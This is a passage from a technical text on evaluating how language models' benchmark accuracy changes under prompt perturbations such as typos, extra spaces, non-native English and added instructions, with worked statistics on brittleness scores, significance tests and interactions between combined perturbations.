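A model can score 50 percent by always getting the same half of the questions right, or by getting every question right half of the time. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the variance of correctness. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = variance between items + average variance within items.

The first term is high when some questions are consistently easier than others, and the second is high when the model answers the same question correctly under one variant and incorrectly under another. Suppose a model answers three questions under four variants each.

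| Item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share correct | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Overall, 6 of 12 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between items is (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²)/3 ≈ 0.167, and the average variance within items is 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083. One third of the variance therefore comes from prompt sensitivity, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score.

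The score was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two closed ones. It was more than half on the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues think models have become similarly competent on these benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could also produce high scores. GPQA is very hard, and a model that guesses will often change its answer when the wording changes.

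With one run per variant, the method can't separate prompt sensitivity from random variation between runs. If the four columns in the table were four runs on identical text, the calculation would still give one third. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their estimates as an upper bound. Running each variant several times would allow a third term for variation between runs.

A model's brittleness score, the share of its variance that falls within items, can also be high when few of its answers change. Suppose one model gets 99 of 100 items right under every variant and the last one right half of the time. Its score is 50 percent, because its accuracy varies so little between items. Another model gets 40 items always right, 40 always wrong and 20 right half of the time. It has 20 times as many unstable items, but its score is only 20 percent. A report should therefore give the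 variance within items as well as the score. The score also depends on which perturbations the tester chose, since harsher ones would raise it for any model.

### Fifty changed answers and almost no change in accuracy

Mean accuracy can hide this instability. In a preview of an unpublished study, Tran applied perturber to the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. One perturbation replaces words with ones they are often confused with, such as "of" with "off". It hardly changed the accuracy of any of the (unnamed) models, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

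The score fell by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten questions. If all fifty changed answers switched between right and wrong, the perturbation made about 30 right answers wrong and about 20 wrong answers right. In one case, changing "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" to begin "Which off the following" changed the model's answer from wind, which is correct, to snow.

Random sampling probably doesn't explain these changes, because the models didn't write out their answers and the test instead ranked fixed choices by the probability the model assigns to each. But some choices may have been almost tied, in which case a tiny shift is enough to change the answer. Tran picked his twelve published examples from the cases where a right answer became wrong, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

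A report should give both the number of broken answers and the number of repaired ones. Counting only the 30 broken answers would overstate the harm to average accuracy, because the 20 repairs partly offset it. The repairs are not evidence of robustness, though, since they don't help a user who asks one of the 30 broken questions.

### The worst of k variants

Another way to report results is to apply the worst-case score from the discussion of attacks to a fixed list of k variants, so the model must get every variant right. Cao and colleagues, in a 2024 paper cited by Romanou and colleagues, consider such a score more informative than an average.

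If a model fails each variant independently 5 percent of the time, the share of questions it answers correctly on all k variants is 0.95ᵏ, which falls quickly as k grows.

| Variants | Mean accuracy | Right under all, failures independent | Right under all, same questions always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 95% |

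With 20 variants, two models with the same mean accuracy could score 36 percent and 95 percent, so the measure adds information to mean accuracy. But a score is meaningless without k, the number of variants, and scores for different values of k aren't comparable. A model that randomly fails 5 percent of the time on identical text would also score 36 percent over 20 runs, so the fair comparison is with k runs on the clean question.

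Brittlebench's "worst" figures, by contrast, are the losses from the perturbation in each group that did the most harm on average over the six benchmarks. Choosing the worst perturbation separately for each benchmark would give an equal or larger loss, and choosing it separately for each question would give an even larger one.

| Measure | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in accuracy | Estimating the loss under ordinary noise | Broken and repaired answers cancel |
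| Broken and repaired answers | Finding out how many answers depend on wording | Includes random changes between runs |
| Worst single perturbation | Deciding which weakness to fix first | Partly selects for bad luck |
| Right under all k variants | Applications where any failure is costly | Depends heavily on k |

For most purposes, the mean change together with the numbers of broken and repaired answers is the best choice. The other two measures are useful additions when the report states how many variants the tester tried.

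### Is the difference real?

Since the clean and perturbed versions come from the same questions, the tester should compare them in pairs. McNemar's test does this with only the answers that changed. If b answers broke and c were repaired, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. For 30 broken and 20 repaired answers, the value is 10²/50 = 2, so the evidence that the confusable words lowered accuracy is weak, even though they changed 50 answers. Romanou and colleagues used the test to compare Claude's answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning repaired 3,413 answers and broke 1,454, which gives a value of about 788, very strong evidence that reasoning raised accuracy.

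Repeating the unperturbed run shows how many answers to expect to change by chance. If answers differ between the unperturbed and perturbed runs for 5 percent of items, and between two unperturbed runs for 3 percent, only about two percentage points are clearly due to the perturbation. The tester should make the repeated runs at the same time and with the same settings as the perturbed ones, because a provider can change a model or its software without notice.

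The number of tests also matters. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of 900 questions and compared each of seven models with its own results on the unaltered questions. The word was polite, random or insulting, with three degrees of insult, so five kinds of word across seven models gave 35 comparisons. Even if the words had no effect, one or two comparisons would be expected to fall below the 5 percent significance threshold by chance.

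Of the 35 results, 24 were significant. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.14 percent, and 17 results still pass. The overall finding therefore holds, but seven individual results are no longer significant, including GPT-5-nano's small drop after polite words, from 64.7 to 63.3 percent. Holm's correction, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result, is a better default because it guards against false positives equally well and never finds fewer effects.

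A significant result can still have the wrong explanation. Random words such as "banana" lowered accuracy more than the most toxic words did on six of the seven models, although Shimgekar and colleagues emphasize the effect of toxicity. Most of the drop seems to come from putting an irrelevant word at the end of the question. The main experiment also required the models to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant, so the losses in the main experiment may be a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

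Their results also show why a report should state losses in points as well as percent. Under the most toxic words, Gemma-2-2B looks more fragile than Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent, losing 36 percent of its accuracy compared with Gemini's 21 percent, but Gemini lost more points. Gemini's accuracy fell by 12.1 points, from 59.1 to 46.9, and Gemma's fell by 8.8, from 24.4 to 15.6.

### Comparing two versions of a model

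*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, July 2026) introduced a tool that lets developers check whether an update has made a model less robust. The tool perturbs a set of labelled texts once, saves the results and runs the old and new versions of the model on them. For each metamorphic relation, it then compares how often the two versions pass. It counts only the source texts that both versions classify correctly, so that neither can pass by repeating a mistake.

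One study tested four BERT-type classifiers that represent successive updates: a base model, a retrained one, a smaller one trained to imitate it, and a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely. In 81 comparisons, a testing tool flagged 16 declines in robustness, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Training the smaller model caused the most flags, and the final compression caused one. All 16 declines involved simple changes to spaces, capitals or spelling in the input text.

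In the clearest case, retraining raised clean accuracy on a natural language inference dataset from 46 to 73 percent but made the model more sensitive to extra spaces, which clean accuracy doesn't measure. On the 7,513 texts that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed correct after extra spaces were added fell from 69 to 45 percent.

A model that ignores its input and always answers "entailment" passes every invariance test, and it starts failing some as soon as it learns to respond to the text. Some of the new version's decline may have this cause, because the first version was a poor classifier. The developer should therefore also compare the two versions' accuracy on all the perturbed texts. If the new version is more accurate there too, blocking its release would leave users with a worse model.

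Alteron flags a decline when it exceeds a threshold that the user can set, regardless of how many texts were tested. This is risky in its fast mode, which samples only a few texts per relation. With 100 texts and a pass rate of 90 percent, each version's rate has a standard error of three points, so a five-point decline could easily be chance. Requiring a decline to be significant in a paired test, as well as above a minimum size, would prevent many false alarms, and a full run before release could still catch smaller declines.

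## Do combined perturbations do more harm than the sum of their parts?

Two perturbations together usually do more harm than either does alone, but this doesn't mean they make each other worse. If typos lower a model's score by five points and synonym swaps lower it by four, addition alone predicts a nine-point loss under both. The few studies that allow this comparison found losses above, below and close to the sum. Two of the largest departures from the sum depend heavily on an unusual score on the clean inputs.

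### How to calculate an interaction

For two perturbations A and B, the interaction is

(drop from A + drop from B) − drop from both.

A positive interaction means that the combination does less harm than the sum of the separate harms (a subadditive effect), and a negative one means that it does more (superadditive). In the earlier example of 100 film reviews, typos and synonym swaps each caused ten failures alone. The interaction is +10 points if together they cause ten failures, 0 if they cause twenty, and −20 if they cause forty.

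These numbers come from individual reviews. The table shows what a review contributes if the model gets the clean version right.

| Typo alone | Synonym alone | Both | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1 |

If the same ten reviews fail in every test, each contributes +1. If forty reviews fail under the combined changes but only twenty of them also fail under a single change, the other twenty contribute −1 each. The average interaction can therefore be zero even when many reviews fail only under the combination, because reviews that fail under either change alone offset them.

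If a combination does at least as much harm as the worse perturbation alone, a positive interaction can't exceed the smaller of the two accuracy drops that the perturbations cause separately. A negative interaction is limited only by how much accuracy the model has left to lose.

### Brittlebench's pairs of perturbations

Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on Qwen3-8B and MMLU, with no worked examples in the prompt. Adding a second perturbation usually made the drop in accuracy worse and rarely offset the first. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. The order of the perturbations affected the result, so each pair has two interactions, one for each order.

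Romanou and colleagues don't say whether the 45% drop is a share of the clean score or a number of percentage points, though their tables give drops in points. They also don't calculate interactions, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Qwen3-8B's two most harmful perturbations, quotation marks and typos, lower its average score on six benchmarks by 16.5 and 8.5 points, or 25 in total. The model's average clean score is 78.5, so a relative drop of 45% would be about 35 points. The worst pair therefore seems to do at least 10 points more harm than the sum of its parts, unless single perturbations do much more damage on MMLU than on the other benchmarks.

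This is strong evidence that large negative interactions can occur, but not that they are typical. The 15 perturbations form 210 ordered pairs, and "up to 45%" describes only the worst of them. Some of the loss may also come from answers that the scoring software couldn't read, as seems to have happened when quotation marks were the only perturbation. The heat map of results may also mix repeats of a single perturbation with compositions, since Romanou and colleagues mention that only paraphrases always ran once.

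The harm from even a single perturbation doesn't always grow in proportion to its severity. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to prompts for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks made little difference, while quotation marks caused sharper drops at high levels. An interaction between two perturbations measured at one pair of severity levels may therefore not hold at another.

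### Beginners' English with typos

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect most directly, in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They rewrote benchmark questions in the kind of English that beginners with eight different first languages might write, with simpler sentences, missing articles and altered word order. They then added keyboard typos at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They always added the typos second, so the study doesn't show the effect of the reverse order.

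The next table gives the interactions on MMLU in percentage points, recalculated from the published accuracies and averaged over the eight language backgrounds.

| Model | Typo rate 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Average | Average stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
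| LLaMA-3-8B | +9.6 | +11.3 | +12.8 | +11.2 | +11.2 |

Three of the four stated averages match, but the one for ChatGPT-5.2 appears to be a mistake. The interaction is within 1.4 points of zero for all 24 of that model's combinations of language and typo rate. Therefore, only the results for LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, support the paper's claim that MMLU shows strong subadditivity.

LLaMA's result is doubtful too. In standard English, the lowest typo rate lowers its score by 10.5 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.0 for the other models. In beginners' English, the same rate lowers it by only 0.9. LLaMA's clean score is 69.2, the same as Qwen's, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The clean score is used to calculate every interaction, so if it is 10 points too high, all of LLaMA's interactions are also 10 points too high.

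Comparing the lowest typo rate with the highest avoids using the clean score. The extra typos lower LLaMA's score by 8.6 points in standard English and 5.4 in beginners' English. By this measure, the interaction is still positive, but only 3.2 points.

On GSM8K, the interaction averaged 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the effects of individual combinations often differed from the sum of their parts. At the highest typo rate, adding the separate losses predicts a drop of 24 to 41 points, depending on the model, but the measured drops were 26 to 33 points. Combinations seem to have done slightly more harm than the sum to the most robust models and less to the most fragile ones. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, all four models had small positive interactions, which could hardly have been large because typos alone lowered scores by only about three points.

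The other three benchmarks call for open-ended answers. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, AlpacaFarm measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and MT-Bench has a judge score whole conversations. The table gives average interactions, in percentage points for the first two and in the judge's units for MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
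|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +8.4 | −6.3 | +9.8 | +0.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | −5.1 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| MT-Bench | −0.208 | −0.149 | +0.123 | −0.028 |

On MT-Bench, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek clearly lost more from the combined perturbations than the sum of the losses from each one alone. ChatGPT-5.2 lost 0.470 from beginners' English alone and 0.224 from the heaviest typos alone. But ChatGPT-5.2's interaction is positive on IFEval and negative on the other two benchmarks, so it has no general tendency.

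These averages also need to be read with some caution. The models ran at temperature 1.0, which makes their answers vary from run to run, and GPT-4o judged both AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench. The paper's overall figures for MT-Bench, IFEval and AlpacaFarm don't match the averages of the four models. For MT-Bench, the paper gives an overall average of −0.028, the same as LLaMA's, but the four models average −0.066.

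### Why the sign depends on the scale

Adding drops assumes that typos cost the same number of points whatever else has happened to the text. It would be just as reasonable to assume that typos remove the same proportion of the right answers, which gives the corrected product from the discussion of TestifAI. If two perturbations follow this proportional scale exactly and leave shares a and b of the clean score r₀, their interaction on the additive scale is

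r₀(1 − a)(1 − b),

which is positive whenever both do harm. A less-than-additive result is therefore what a tester should expect from two perturbations that have nothing to do with each other. It needs no special explanation, such as the "saturation" that Liu and colleagues suggest for LLaMA.

A multiple-choice test needs a further correction, because a model that guesses among four options gets about 25 percent right. The above-chance scale subtracts this 25 percent from every score, multiplies the remaining proportions and adds the 25 percent back.

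Taking the published figures at face value, LLaMA has a clean score of 69.2. The score drops by 20.6 points to 48.6 with beginners' English, by 19.1 points to 50.1 with typos at the highest rate, and by 26.9 points to 42.3 with both.

- On the additive scale, the predicted score is 69.2 − 20.6 − 19.1 = 29.5.
- On the proportional scale, it is 48.6 × 50.1 / 69.2 = 35.2.
- On the above-chance scale, it is 25 + (23.6 × 25.1) / 44.2 = 38.4.

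The table compares these predictions with the measured scores and does the same for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Scale | LLaMA, predicted | LLaMA, measured | Interaction | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, measured | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 29.5 | 42.3 | +12.8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | +1.2 |
| Proportional | 35.2 | 42.3 | +7.1 | 51.0 | 50.9 | −0.1 |
| Above chance | 38.4 | 42.3 | +3.9 | 51.7 | 50.9 | −0.8 |

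LLaMA's interaction stays positive but loses more than two thirds of its size. Qwen's changes sign, so the same four accuracies could support a report that the perturbations partly overlap or that they make each other slightly worse. (At this size, sampling error could also account for either.)

LLaMA's remaining 3.9 points may come from the suspicious clean score. If the true clean score were 60, the lowest typo rate would reduce LLaMA's score by 1.3 points, similar to the other models' drops. The additive interaction at the highest rate would then be 3.6 points, and the above-chance interaction would be less than half a point.

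The best scale depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many more requests will fail needs the additive scale, since lost points are failed requests. On multiple-choice tests, the above-chance scale seems better for judging whether two perturbations affect each other. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four scores so that readers can recalculate the interaction on another scale.

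### Added instructions in code generation

Changing the scale doesn't remove every large interaction. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of three additions to a programming prompt: an output format (JSON or XML), a persona (generic or expert developer), and a description of the task as moderately important or extremely urgent. Each addition could also be left out, which gave 27 conditions. They ran each condition on the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests.

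These additions change the meaning of the prompt. A request for JSON changes what the model must produce, even though the program has to pass the same tests. The results are therefore more about competing instructions than robustness to messy input.

The largest interaction was −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The scores below are percentages of problems solved. The scores for urgency alone and the persona alone are derived from the published predictions.

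| Prompt | Score | Change from clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 73.8 | |
| JSON only | 79.3 | +5.5 |
| Moderate urgency only | 82.3 | +8.5 |
| Expert persona only | 71.3 | −2.4 |
| All three, predicted by addition | 85.4 | +11.6 |
| All three, measured | 73.2 | −0.6 |

GPT-4o-mini solved only one problem fewer with all three additions than with none. The 12.2 points are gains that did not add up when the additions were combined, so Jadhav and colleagues misleadingly call them "degradation" equivalent to about 20 additional failures. The lowest score in the 27 conditions, 70.1 percent, appears to come from the generic persona alone, and no triple combination scored that low.

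The choice of scale matters little here. Multiplying the failure rates instead of adding the changes gives a predicted score of 84.7 percent, which is almost as far from the measured 73.2 percent as the additive prediction is.

The baseline matters much more. With three additions, the interaction works out as

score with all three + 2 × clean score − the three single scores,

so any error in the clean score counts twice. GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.5 percent over all 27 conditions but only 73.8 on the clean prompt. If the clean score had also been 78.5, the average interaction over the eight triple combinations would have been +1.8 points, not −7.6. All eight were negative, but they share one baseline, so they aren't eight independent confirmations.

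The clean scores may be unreliable. The reasoning model o3-mini solved only 59.8 percent of problems with the clean prompt but about 88 percent when the prompt asked for JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to the model's hidden reasoning and exclude the model from the interaction analysis. But their software may have failed to extract some correct programs from free-form answers, which would lower the clean score of any model whose answers had the same problem.

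The larger GPT-4o had an average interaction of −4.2 points. Adding the separate effects predicted a score of 94.5 percent for two of its XML combinations, but no model scored above 91.5 in any condition, so a ceiling effect probably explains part of the shortfall. GPT-4o's results also contradict the paper's general conclusion that JSON interacts more strongly than XML. Its average interaction was −1.1 points for the JSON combinations and −7.3 for the XML ones, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4o-mini. XML may still be the better choice for these two models because XML combinations usually scored higher.

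The newer GPT-4.1 models had average interactions of +1.3 and +1.7 points. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that training for instruction-following made these models resistant. This is plausible, but the models also started at 87.2 and 89.6 percent, so they had less to gain from each addition, which left less room for the combined gain to fall short of the sum of the separate gains. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

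### Nearly additive shifts in log-likelihood

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, so it can miss large changes in a model's probabilities. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured those changes directly in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. For a fixed set of prompts and responses, they calculated the log-likelihood of each response, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it after the prompt. They then repeated this with "Let's think step by step." added to the prompt, with the prompt written twice, and with both changes.

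Across 552 open models, the average shift from applying both changes together was close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a correlation of 0.987. The correlation would be just as high if every combined shift were half of the sum, so Oyama and colleagues also compared the shifts response by response and found a median error of 6.2 percent. However, they divided the error by a quantity that includes how far the model already was from the average model, so the error relative to the shift alone may be larger.

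Changes in task scores were also roughly additive. On five benchmarks, the sum of the separate changes correlated with the combined change at 0.84 to 0.92. Both operations leave the original words intact, so these results may not apply to typos or deleted words.

Log-likelihood has no chance level and no ceiling at 100 percent, which may be one reason effects add up more neatly there. But effects that add exactly in log-likelihood can still interact in accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly when its margin, the log-likelihood of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one, is positive. If two perturbations each lower the margin by 2 and together lower it by exactly 4, a model with a margin of 3 answers correctly under either perturbation alone but incorrectly under both.

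| Clean margin | After A | After B | After both | Contribution to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, wrong | −1, wrong | −3, wrong | +1 |
| 3 | 1, right | 1, right | −1, wrong | −1 |
| 5 | 3, right | 3, right | 1, right | 0 |

A benchmark with many narrow margins has a positive interaction, and one with many moderate margins has a negative interaction, even though the perturbations don't affect each other. Combinations may therefore seem to harm a strong model with moderate margins more than a weak one. The GSM8K results fit this pattern, and the MT-Bench results roughly fit it, since the two strongest models had the most negative interactions. The IFEval results don't fit, because ChatGPT-5.2 had the highest clean score and a clearly positive interaction.

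Distances can also mislead by making combined effects look smaller than the sum of their parts. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines prompts that reveal things about the user, such as race and age. Two such cues together changed the model's responses by about two thirds of the sum of their separate effects. This result concerns the size of the change, not accuracy. If the measure behaves like an ordinary distance, part of the shortfall may come from geometry, since two shifts of length 1 at right angles combine to a shift of 1.41, or 71 percent of the sum.

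### What else could cause an interaction?

Floor effects, the most familiar explanation for a positive interaction, can't explain LLaMA's result on MMLU. A floor effect occurs when a model is already close to guessing and has little accuracy left to lose. The mismatch was already there with beginners' English and the lowest typo rate, when LLaMA still scored almost 48 percent, far above the 25 percent for guessing. Heavier typos lowered its score by another five points.

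Two perturbations can also damage the same tokens. Once a typo has broken an important word into unfamiliar pieces, a second typo in that word may do little more harm, which makes the interaction positive. If the edits hit different words that carry the same information, the model may still perform well after losing either one and fail only when both are gone, which makes the interaction negative. A tester could distinguish these cases by comparing two tests with the same number of edits, one with both perturbations in the same words and one with them in different words.

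A positive interaction can also appear because one edit overwrites or blocks another, or because the first leaves less text for the second to change. In Liu and colleagues' study, the typo tool favours longer words. Text rewritten as beginners' English probably has fewer of them, so the same typo rate may affect different words after the rewriting. Comparing the saved texts would show whether this happened.

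**Lost validity** can shift the measured interaction in either direction. If one perturbation makes a question unanswerable, the other can't do further harm. If the question becomes unanswerable only when both are present, the model's failure looks like a negative interaction, even though no reader could have done better.

A serious concern for the study of beginners' English is that the rewriting may have removed technical details that the questions needed. The rewriting alone lowered ChatGPT-5.2's MMLU score by about 15 points, three times as much as the heaviest typos did, and the other models lost 13 to 21 points. Liu and colleagues rely on the rewriting tool to preserve meaning and report no human check of the combined texts. Asking people to answer a sample of questions from all four conditions would show how much of each loss is due to the texts themselves.

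### How much data an interaction needs

Sampling error is a bigger problem for interactions than for single drops, because an interaction combines four scores. At around 70 percent accuracy on 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the four errors were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of 2.9 points, and its 95 percent interval would extend almost six points in each direction. Most of the MMLU interactions above are smaller than that.

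Using the same questions in all four conditions usually makes the estimate much more precise. The tester can give each question its contribution from the first table in this section, reversing the sign for repaired answers, and calculate the standard error from those contributions. If 5 percent of questions contribute +1, 5 percent contribute −1 and the rest contribute 0, the standard error is one point instead of 2.9.

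The standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report don't serve this purpose, because they describe how the interaction varies between languages and typo rates. All 24 combinations for a model share the same clean score, so an error in that score shifts them all together and barely affects their spread. Running the clean questions several times would reduce the part of this error that comes from randomness in the model's answers, and would take little extra compute because every interaction uses the same clean runs.
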